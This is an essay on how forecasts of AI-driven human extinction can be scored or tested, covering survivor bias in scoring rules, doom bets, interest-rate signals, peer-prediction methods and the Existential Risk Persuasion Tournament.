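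Predictions of human extinction face a one-sided test, because nobody would be left to judge them if they came true. Nate Soares said in an interview that it looks to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today. If people are still here in ten years, they can count that against him, but if they aren't, nobody can count it in his favour. Public track records on this question can therefore only shift in favour of optimists.

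Other outcomes would leave people to judge the forecast, but would come too late for the forecaster. In the newest AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098. A researcher who was 40 when she answered would be about 114 by then. Her successors could still score her forecast, but she wouldn't learn from the result, and it wouldn't help anyone decide today whether to trust her.

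Someone who predicts extinction without a deadline should lower her estimate as years pass without it, even though she can always say "not yet". Suppose she gives extinction a 50 percent chance and thinks that, if it comes, it is equally likely at any time in the next twenty years. Ten years without extinction rule out 25 of those 50 percentage points, so her probability should then be 25 ÷ (25 + 50), or 33 percent. If she still says 50 percent, she has either learned something alarming or moved her predicted dates later. A listener can ask her now what she will say in ten years if nothing has happened. If she answers "still 50 percent" and expects no other news, she is assigning no probability to extinction in the next ten years.

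Many forecasts also depend on a condition that may never hold. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. If governments stop everyone from building it, the title is never tested. If someone builds it and everyone dies, nobody is left to confirm the claim. The only result anyone could observe is that someone built a superintelligence and people survived, which would prove the title false. A forecast of 80 percent can't be definitively proved false in this way.

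Conditional forecasts often matter most for policy. Suppose an adviser puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 30 percent without a treaty and 5 percent with one. Her case for the treaty rests on the difference between the two numbers, but once governments sign, nobody can score the 30 percent forecast because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Comparing countries or decades would not help much, since governments tend to sign treaties after frightening incidents, when the danger may already be higher than usual.

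### Warnings that change the outcome

Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026) about an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France. The king had decided to execute the astrologer, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, so the king spared him. His survival doesn't show he could see the future, because the prediction changed what the king did.

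A warning about AI could have the same effect. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if governments do nothing and 5 percent if they impose strict controls, which they will do only if a respected forecaster puts the risk at 20 percent or more. If she says 40 percent, they act and the risk falls to 5 percent, whereas a forecast of 5 percent leaves it at 40. No single number she could publish would be correct, so she would have to give both, each with its condition.

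If governments impose the controls and no catastrophe follows, her critics will call the warning a false alarm and her supporters will say it worked. She gave survival a 95 percent chance under the controls, and a rival who thought the risk was 1 percent all along gave it 99 percent, so the outcome favours the rival by only 1.04 to 1. "The warning worked" can become as convenient an excuse as "not yet". It is more credible if she said beforehand which measures would lower her estimate of the risk, and governments then adopted them.

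### Scoring only the survivors

Organisers of a forecasting tournament could include a question about extinction and score it if anyone is left. That would destroy the forecasters' incentive to be honest. Let *p* be a forecaster's credence that humanity will be extinct by the deadline, and let *q* be the probability she reports. If humanity dies out, she receives no score. If it survives, the result is 0, and her Brier penalty (the squared difference between forecast and result) is *q*². Her expected penalty is therefore:

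*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (1 − *p*)*q*²

For any *p* below 1, the expected penalty is lowest when *q* is 0. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 30 percent likely expects a penalty of 0.063 if she says so and no penalty if she says zero. If she thinks it is 90 percent likely, she expects a penalty of 0.081 for saying so and still none for saying zero.

The ordinary Brier score is proper because its second part, *p*(1 − *q*)², penalizes a low forecast when the event occurs. Without survivors, nobody can impose that penalty, so a forecast of zero gets the best expected score. The logarithmic score has the same fault, since its expected value becomes (1 − *p*) log (1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is zero.

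Forecasters may report their real credences anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputations. But the scoring doesn't reward them for it, because whoever said zero will have the best score on that question whenever there are scores to compare.

Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, have the same problem. Traders usually read the price of a one-dollar contract as a probability, so a price of 30 cents suggests 30 percent. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity is extinct by 2040 can never pay anyone, while one that pays a dollar if humanity survives will pay in every future where its owner can spend the money. Suppose the survival contract costs 95 cents, and a trader who thinks extinction is 50 percent likely would otherwise keep that money in an account that earns no interest until 2040. She does better by buying the contract, because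 if everyone dies, the money in the account is just as useless to her.

Apart from interest and fees, the price of the extinction contract should therefore fall towards zero whatever traders believe about the risk. A trader might still buy it hoping to sell it for more when people next become alarmed. The price would then depend on traders' guesses about other people's fears rather than on their own views of the risk.

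A prediction market can work properly if it covers only futures with survivors. The Manifold market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether Yudkowsky will then admit he was wrong. It resolves as "N/A" (not applicable) if every human dies within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated. This rule suits the question, but it means the price contains no information about how likely everyone is to die.

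### Whether past survival shows safety

According to an argument known as the anthropic shadow, humanity's record of survival is weak evidence that it won't die out, though people who doubt that it will often cite that record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that historical frequencies systematically understate the risk of fatal catastrophes, because nobody can find one in their own past. Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far.

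The 2010 paper uses a simple model in which a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and life survives an eruption only one time in ten. Each period then has a 5 percent chance of an eruption that life survives and a 50 percent chance of no eruption, so eruptions occur in 5 out of every 55 periods that life survives, or one in eleven. Survivors who took this frequency as the true probability would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

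In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but denies the conclusion. The calculation gives what survivors will find if the chance of eruption is known, but survivors don't know that chance and need to infer it from what they have found.

Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Given that life has survived, a single eruption favours one in two by about 3.9 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and his colleagues noticed. But survival is also evidence. Life would have had a 0.14 percent chance of surviving all eleven periods if the chance of an eruption were one in two, and a 39 percent chance if it were one in eleven, so survival favours one in eleven by about 281 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour one in eleven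 by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Seeing one head in eleven coin tosses would give the same ratio, so the deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the result.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence didn't depend on the number of eruptions. Unlike a person on Earth, she could have discovered that life there had died out. Both have the same facts about the eruptions, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate. If neither finds any eruptions, an estimated frequency of zero will probably be a little too low, but the same is true of estimating that a coin never lands heads because it has landed tails a thousand times in a row.

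In the discussion under Eli Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Lukas Finnveden found a case in which a small anthropic shadow effect returns. There are two inhabited planets, and each person reasons as though they were randomly drawn from everyone who ever lives. Survival is still evidence of safety, but it lowers a 50 percent credence in the high-risk hypothesis only to 38.5 percent, compared with 35.7 percent under another common rule for such reasoning. Another commenter replied that the gap came from a separate puzzle about whether people should expect to live in a world with few inhabitants, and Finnveden found this persuasive.

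Thomas's objection seems right, but it gives little reassurance about AI. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. At an extinction risk of 7 in 100,000 a year, the species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so its survival is strong evidence that the natural risk is lower. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, which made this kind of estimate, deliberately left out dangers that people create. Our survival of volcanoes and asteroids is almost no evidence about the risk from a machine that didn't exist during that time.

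### Paying the pessimist first

A forecaster can't be paid after extinction, but a sponsor can pay her in advance. Suppose the sponsor pays her *q*² − ⅔*q*³ when she reports a probability *q* of extinction, and she returns *q*² if humanity survives. If her actual credence is *p*, her expected gain is *pq*² − ⅔*q*³. The slope is 2*q*(*p* − *q*), so raising her report increases her expected gain until *q* equals *p* and reduces it after that. She therefore does best by reporting honestly, provided that she values later money as much as money now and will actually repay what she owes.

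The economist Bryan Caplan made a simpler bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and they are much clearer than most forecasts of doom. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Caplan would win even if an AI dictatorship ruled them. He would also win if a person deliberately used an AI under their own control to end the world, although he would probably not be alive to collect.

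The bet implies a break-even probability, at which Yudkowsky neither gains nor loses on average. Suppose he regards 2 percent a year above inflation as fair compensation for waiting. Over 13 years, $100 now is then worth 100 × 1.02<sup>13</sup>, or about $129. He repays $200 only if the world survives, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when:

200(1 − *p*) = 129, which gives *p* ≈ 35%

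On these assumptions, the bet is good for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of human extinction by AI before 2030 is above 35 percent, and good for Caplan if he thinks it is lower. That threshold depends heavily on the interest rate.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Someone who strongly prefers money now to money later would take the $100 without believing in doom. Caplan calls the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because at that rate he could double his money in 13 years without the bet.

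The 35 percent figure also depends on Yudkowsky having had no cheaper way to get $100. If a bank would have lent it to him at 4 percent above inflation, he would have owed about $167 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would have had to repay neither the loan nor the bet if the world had ended. He should then have preferred the loan. If he could borrow only on a credit card at 15 percent, he should have preferred the bet. His credence would not have affected the choice in either case.

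The risk of default also lowers the break-even, to 28 percent if both men expect a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky won't pay even though the world survives. The terms pass the debt to his main heir, but only if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

The stakes are also small enough for other motives to outweigh the money. If public attention to his warning were worth another $30 to Yudkowsky, the break-even probability would fall from 35 to 16 percent. He certainly had some motive besides profit, since the terms required Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

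In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reported that Greg Colbourn had accepted the same terms, taking $250 now and agreeing to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. At 2 percent interest, Colbourn breaks even if the probability of doom by then is about 46 percent. Because repayment is less than four years away, the effective interest rate is more than 18 percent a year. The bet therefore suggests a strong belief in imminent doom, unless Colbourn had very poor access to credit or wanted the publicity.

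Neither bet will show whose probability was accurate. Suppose Yudkowsky put the chance that people will still be here in 2030 at 60 percent and Caplan put it at 99 percent. If people are still here, Caplan gets his $200, but that outcome was only 1.65 times as likely on his estimate as on Yudkowsky's (0.99 ÷ 0.6). Yudkowsky could fairly say that he, too, had thought survival more likely than not.

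### Saving and borrowing

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he says they obviously would do if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, but it is much weaker against Evan Hubinger's 10 percent risk in a decade. A steady risk of that size lowers the effective interest rate on a loan by only about one percentage point, and the borrower would still have a 90 percent chance of having to repay it.

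Soares did change his finances. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said, according to Business Today. He still has a 401(k), an American retirement account, from his time at Google, but hasn't paid into it for about a decade.

His choice makes sense given his forecast. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent in every decade, and $100 of savings earns 5 percent a year above inflation. After 25 years the savings would grow to about $339, but humanity has only an 18 percent chance of lasting that long, so their expected value is $60, less than the original $100. If the risk is 10 percent a decade, the expected value is $260, and saving is still worthwhile. So a worried researcher who keeps paying into a pension may still be sincere.

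Soares's decision not to save makes his sincerity easier to believe than if he had only given a number. But someone who expected AI to make everybody rich within ten years would have equally little reason to save. His behaviour is evidence that he expects ordinary life to end soon, but he still has to explain how he expects it to end. Sincere forecasts can also be wrong, as they were for followers of doomsday preachers who gave away their houses.

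### What interest rates reveal

If enough people behaved like Soares, interest rates would rise, because lenders would have to offer more to persuade anyone to save. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a blog post, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

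*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive, *g* is the expected growth rate, and *σ* is how much people dislike uneven spending over time. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the paper's threshold for AI that transforms the economy for the better, implies a rate of 31 percent. A risk of extinction also raises the rate, because it increases *ρ*.

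At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the rate at 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

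The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner comes mostly from risks to individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But in both cases the rest of the world would carry on after they died, and the economists found essentially no direct evidence on how a risk to everyone affects interest rates.

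Critics have questioned whether expectations of transformative AI raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025), an economist at New York University, found in one model that such expectations could push rates up well before any breakthrough. But in a later model of his, the rate on safe assets falls to near zero even as growth accelerates from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If that is possible, low rates don't show that investors expect slow progress.

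Bond prices have also moved in the opposite direction from what the simple formula predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns that investors demand, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

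On the simplest reading, good news about AI led investors to expect lower growth, or to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect more growth. For example, the gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save much of their income. They credit Kung and his co-authors with the idea that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron discuss the same puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. We can't tell from the bond data which explanation is right.

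Interest rates would be a poor test of Musk's 80/20 even if the original formula were correct. Expecting prosperity or annihilation raises the rate, so a high rate would show that investors expected an enormous change, but not which one. Share prices don't separate the two cleanly either, because rapid growth raises both companies' future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

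The rate also reflects only a forecast by investors, who can be wrong. Chow and his co-authors estimate that, if investors are wrong about AI, there could easily be $1 trillion to gain in the US government bond market alone. A trader who expects abundance can collect her profit after it arrives, but one who expects extinction profits only if other investors become frightened and push rates up while she still has time to spend the money.

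## Scoring forecasts when the outcome is never seen

A sponsor who can't wait until 2100 for the outcome can grade forecasts now by comparing them with one another. In the simplest scheme, two people answer the same question separately and win a prize if their answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes that work without a known answer and shows that this one can reward people for withholding what they know. In one example, two players have to label a photograph of a lynx. One recognises it as an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will, so she writes "lynx" to improve her chance of winning.

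More elaborate methods try to give forecasters a reason to use what they know. These methods can pay forecasters immediately, so they don't reward people for giving extinction a probability of zero, as scoring by the survivors would. The main difficulty is finding a good substitute for the outcome.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, replace the unseen outcome with a second team's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Both teams get the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median, the middle answer when its answers are put in order. Her prize is reduced by a penalty that grows with the square of her distance from that median. If the median is 10 percent, an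 answer of 14 percent reduces her prize by four times as much as an answer of 12 percent.

If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly, she should do the same, because her own careful estimate is then her best guess at its estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other.

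But people can also converge on less careful answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if all three give the same estimate of pandemic deaths. They can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by working harder alone, since a better answer wouldn't match the other two. The same is true if all three stop at 100 million.

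Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the full modelling. An answer of zero can no longer win, so both have a reason to do the modelling and answer 500 million. This solution assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. That may be reasonable for pandemic deaths, but people who have studied AI for years give probabilities of doom from below 0.1 percent to above 95 percent.

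Private information is another difficulty. If a forecaster has read a revealing article in a language that few people know, and the other team hasn't seen it, using it will only take her further from their median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 percent. The finder would still have to persuade enough teammates to move the median. And large teams don't help a researcher at an AI company who has seen confidential test results that nobody on the other team could find.

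Forecasters might also be lazy, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. To discourage this, Karger and colleagues suggest anonymous teams, required contributions to the discussion, and extra prizes for good explanations.

Squaring the distances also creates a problem for very small probabilities. If the other team's median is 0.01 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent is ten times too high, but her penalty is only 0.0000008. That is less than a thousandth of the penalty for saying 13 percent when the median is 10 percent. Forecasters therefore have almost no financial reason to work out whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

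### Testing it on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers everyone would soon know. In June 2021 they asked people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for paid studies, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The 1,284 people who remained after exclusions had been randomly assigned to three groups, each with five $100 prizes.

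In the Brier group, the prizes went to those whose forecasts came closest to the actual results. In the reciprocal group, they went to those who came closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The researchers drew the control group's winners at random, so accuracy did not improve anyone's chance of a prize.

Everyone gave five numbers for each quantity, ranging from one they thought it had a 5 percent chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95 percent chance of falling below. The researchers graded the middle number alone and then all five. Errors are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower is better.

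| Group | People | Median error, middle number | Median error, all five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle number, the reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group, and both clearly beat the control group. But with standard errors of about 0.05 in each group, the data can't rule out a real gap of 0.1 between the reciprocal and Brier groups, which would be about half of the benefit of ordinary scoring. On all five numbers, the reciprocal group was slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group. It improved on the control group by 0.19, about two-thirds as much as the Brier group's 0.29.

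Lehmann points out that this experiment didn't test the full method, because the participants predicted a separate panel of experts instead of each other. If they assumed that superforecasters are nearly always right, predicting the superforecasters meant much the same to them as predicting the truth. The experiment therefore shows that a respected panel can motivate people to be accurate, but not what happens when two teams try to predict each other's forecasts.

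Experiments in which participants predict one another provide less evidence. Lehmann and Karger and colleagues both discuss one in which 167 people forecast the box office revenue of Australian films and earned more if they were close to the group's median. They beat random guessing, but did much better on other questions that the researchers scored against actual revenues. Those questions may have been easier. Lehmann calls the evidence for the whole family of methods "limited and generally weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most of the methods are so complicated that participants don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

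### Two teams that agreed

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. In the summer of 2020, they asked both teams how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. Ordinary scoring couldn't work for policies the government didn't adopt.

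The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order by lives saved, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had no contact. Both also underestimated deaths. The combined median forecast for 2020, made in early August, was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

These deaths were observable, so we know the forecasters were wrong. On the policy questions, a similar error would have gone unnoticed, and forecasters who shared it would have earned high scores. Some rankings, such as the low position of contact tracing, fit later research. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order above every other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most that American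 states adopted.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, but only by about 15 percent on average.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, who studies decision-making at MIT, proposed a method that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. A person who gives answer *k* receives:

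log(*x*<sub>k</sub> ÷ *g*<sub>k</sub>) + Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> log(*y*<sub>j</sub> ÷ *x*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who gave answer *k*, and *g*<sub>k</sub> is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is positive if the answer was more common than people predicted. The second term is a sum over all possible answers *j* and measures the accuracy of the person's own predictions, *y*<sub>j</sub>. It is zero if they were perfect and negative otherwise. An organiser can give the second term more or less weight.

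Suppose 100 researchers say whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and 30 say yes. Those 30 all predicted that 30 percent would say yes, while the other 70 predicted 15 percent. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 18.5 percent, so "yes" was more common than predicted, and each person who said it earns log₂(30 ÷ 18.5), or 0.70 bits. They lose nothing for their predictions, which were exactly right. Each person who said no loses 0.20 bits because "no" was less common than predicted, and another 0.10 bits for an inaccurate prediction, for a total of −0.30.

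A researcher who expects a catastrophe can count her own opinion as evidence of how common that opinion is. She should therefore give a higher estimate than people who don't share it, and expect them to underestimate how many will say yes. That makes her honest answer the one most likely to be surprisingly common. The argument assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs about how opinions vary, reason in the same way from their own opinions, and expect everyone else to be honest.

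Even then, the truth serum rewards sincerity. The 30 researchers who said yes got the higher score because their colleagues had underestimated how many would say yes. That underestimate has no direct connection with whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, try to estimate the Brier score that a forecast would get if the outcome were known. They begin with a case in which the organiser has an answer key with a known error rate.

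Let *b*₁ be the Brier score that a forecast would get if the event occurred, and *b*₀ the score if it didn't. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the key wrongly has "no" for an event that occurred, and *e*₀ the chance that it wrongly has "yes" for one that didn't. The corrected score is:

- if the key has "yes": [(1 − *e*₀)*b*₁ − *e*₁*b*₀] ÷ (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)
- if the key has "no": [(1 − *e*₁)*b*₀ − *e*₀*b*₁] ÷ (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)

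Suppose the key is wrong 20 percent of the time, whether or not the event occurred. A forecast of 80 percent has a true score of 0.04 if the event occurred (*b*₁) and 0.64 if it didn't (*b*₀). Its corrected score is −0.16 when the key is marked "yes" and 0.84 when it is marked "no". If the event occurred, the key is marked "yes" four times out of five, so the corrected score averages 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04. If it didn't occur, the average is 0.64. The corrected scores therefore equal the true ones on average, although any single score may be far off.

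An organiser with no answer key can score a forecaster against another forecaster's answers, treating them as an unreliable key and estimating the key's error rates from how often people agree across many questions. Liu and Chen's version gives each question to three people. The organiser must know whether "yes" or "no" is the right answer more often over the whole set. The method also assumes that people's errors are independent given the true answer, and that each person's reliability is the same on every question.

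Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgments with known answers. The scores it produced without using those answers ranked people's reports much as ordinary scores did. In data from a large forecasting competition, the method's scores were also close to participants' true average Brier scores.

These tests used many separate questions, so one person's mistake on an election could cancel another's mistake on a treaty. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are unlikely to meet the method's requirement that errors be independent. If three forecasters rely on the same essay and it is wrong, they will agree, and the method will rate them as more reliable because they do.

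### Self-resolving prediction markets

Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen have designed a prediction market that works even if the outcome is never seen. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier prices, and set a new one. After each trade, the market closes with some fixed probability, say one in twenty. The organiser then treats the last price as the true probability and grades the earlier traders against it with a logarithmic score. The last few traders receive a payment that doesn't depend on a later price.

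Suppose a trader in a prediction market raises the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 20, and the market later closes at 30. With catastrophe weighted at 30 percent and no catastrophe at 70, her price scores 0.18 bits better than the earlier one. If the market had closed at 10 percent instead, her price would have scored 0.05 bits worse.

The last trader has her own information as well as what the earlier prices reveal, so her price should be better informed than the earlier ones. If all the traders reason correctly from the same starting beliefs and have independent evidence, an earlier trader's best prediction of the final price is her own honest estimate. She can't predict which way later evidence will move the price, because if she could, she would already have moved it that way.

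This argument also depends on the last trader having useful evidence about AI risk. If traders have only each other's opinions, the price can settle on a popular number, and nothing in the market will correct it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply peer prediction to AI risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Finally, the combined teams saw one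 another's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For later dates, they used a version of reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the organisers scored those predictions. This removes the temptation to report the expected majority opinion as one's own belief, but the reciprocal score doesn't directly reward anyone for getting their own probability right.

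The superforecasters and the AI experts never came close to agreeing about AI. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the experts' was 3 percent. The organisers had hoped that combining expertise with forecasting skill would produce a consensus, but it didn't in most risk categories, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

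The same announcement reports that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The experts who did best on this measure also gave lower estimates than their colleagues, with a median of 3 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, close to the superforecasters' 2.13 percent.

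The same pattern would appear even if nobody understood the debate, so it doesn't show that the people who understood it best had found the lower, more accurate number. Suppose each participant assumes that the typical superforecaster agrees with her. The superforecasters' median is 0.38 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent will miss that median by 0.28 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 20 percent will miss by almost 20. The people with low estimates would score best even if the real risk were 20 percent.

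Some participants probably projected their own views onto others. The organisers found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting others' forecasts, but only when predicting fellow superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have known each other's opinions without knowing more about AI.

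A defender of the inference could reply that someone who badly misjudges her colleagues' views has probably not listened to their arguments, which would be a reason to trust her less, whichever side she is on. There is also some evidence that people who predict others well make better short-range forecasts. But this does not establish that they forecast the distant future better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, when 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, short-run accuracy showed no correlation with views on long-run risk.

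The choice between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters' can matter more than anything else in an analysis. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics, and calculated that the annual risk of extinction was 140 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. He leans towards the superforecasters. Their skill at predicting one another's forecasts is little reason to trust them more, since a group can be very good at this and still share a mistake.

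### Rewarding a shared error

Peer prediction can leave a shared error uncorrected, and it can also give people who have noticed the error a reason to hide it. Suppose a well-known survey puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. Each forecaster also has private evidence, and everyone knows that it deserves the same weight as the survey. One forecaster's evidence points to 25 percent, so her honest estimate is 15 percent.

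If she has to predict the other team's forecasts, she should expect their evidence to point to 15 percent on average, since that is her best estimate of the truth. They will combine it with the survey's 5 percent and say about 10, so she should say 10 too. But if the others reason in the same way, they will give even more weight to the survey, and she should say 7.5. Repeating this reasoning takes her to 6.25 and then closer to 5 with each step. Everybody ends up repeating the survey, so the forecasts don't reveal the evidence for a higher number.

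Karger and colleagues avoid this result in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters have no shared information beforehand and care at least a little about being right. Caring about being right helps even when forecasters do share information. If everyone in the example cares as much about the truth as about matching the other team, the forecaster's report settles at 11.7 percent. She passes on some of her private evidence, but less than if she had said what she thought.

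The tournament's participants had well-known numbers to repeat. According to one reader, the organisers' background notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5 percent. One participant suspected that many others had treated these estimates as an upper limit.

Experiments suggest that dishonest agreement is a real danger. Liu and Chen cite a peer prediction experiment in which participants settled on untruthful answers more often than truthful ones. Later schemes pay the most when everyone is honest, but at least one dishonest arrangement usually pays just as well.

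Supporters of these methods can fairly reply that no scoring rule can supply information that nobody has. The COVID-19 teams might have missed just as badly under ordinary scoring, and their forecast for 2020 was similar to other projections made weeks later. For a question about 2100, the realistic alternative is to ask people for their views without giving them an incentive to be careful, and the control group in the 2021 experiment did worse than both other groups. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) recommends using peer measures to supplement objective accuracy scores.

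An organiser can also mix in questions that she will be able to check. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty as long as there is some chance, however small, that the answer will be checked. For example, a sponsor could ask forecasters whether ten scientific findings will hold up, then pay to repeat only one of the studies, chosen at random. This helps when answers are expensive to check, but not with human extinction, where the answer can't be found in advance at any price.

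### Coherence checks

A critic can sometimes show that a set of forecasts is wrong by checking whether the probabilities are consistent, without knowing the outcome or consulting a second forecaster. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so a death toll of at least 10,000 can't be more probable than one of at least 1,000.

Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 6 cents that pays $1 if AI kills at least 1,000 people by 2030, and another for 9 cents that pays $1 if AI kills at least 10,000 people by then. A trader can buy the first and sell the second, and be 3 cents ahead. If AI kills fewer than 1,000 people, neither contract pays and she keeps the 3 cents. If it kills at least 10,000, she receives a dollar on the first contract and owes a dollar on the second, so she still keeps the 3 cents. If the number is in between, she keeps the 3 cents and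 receives a dollar. Since she can't lose, at least one of the prices must be wrong.

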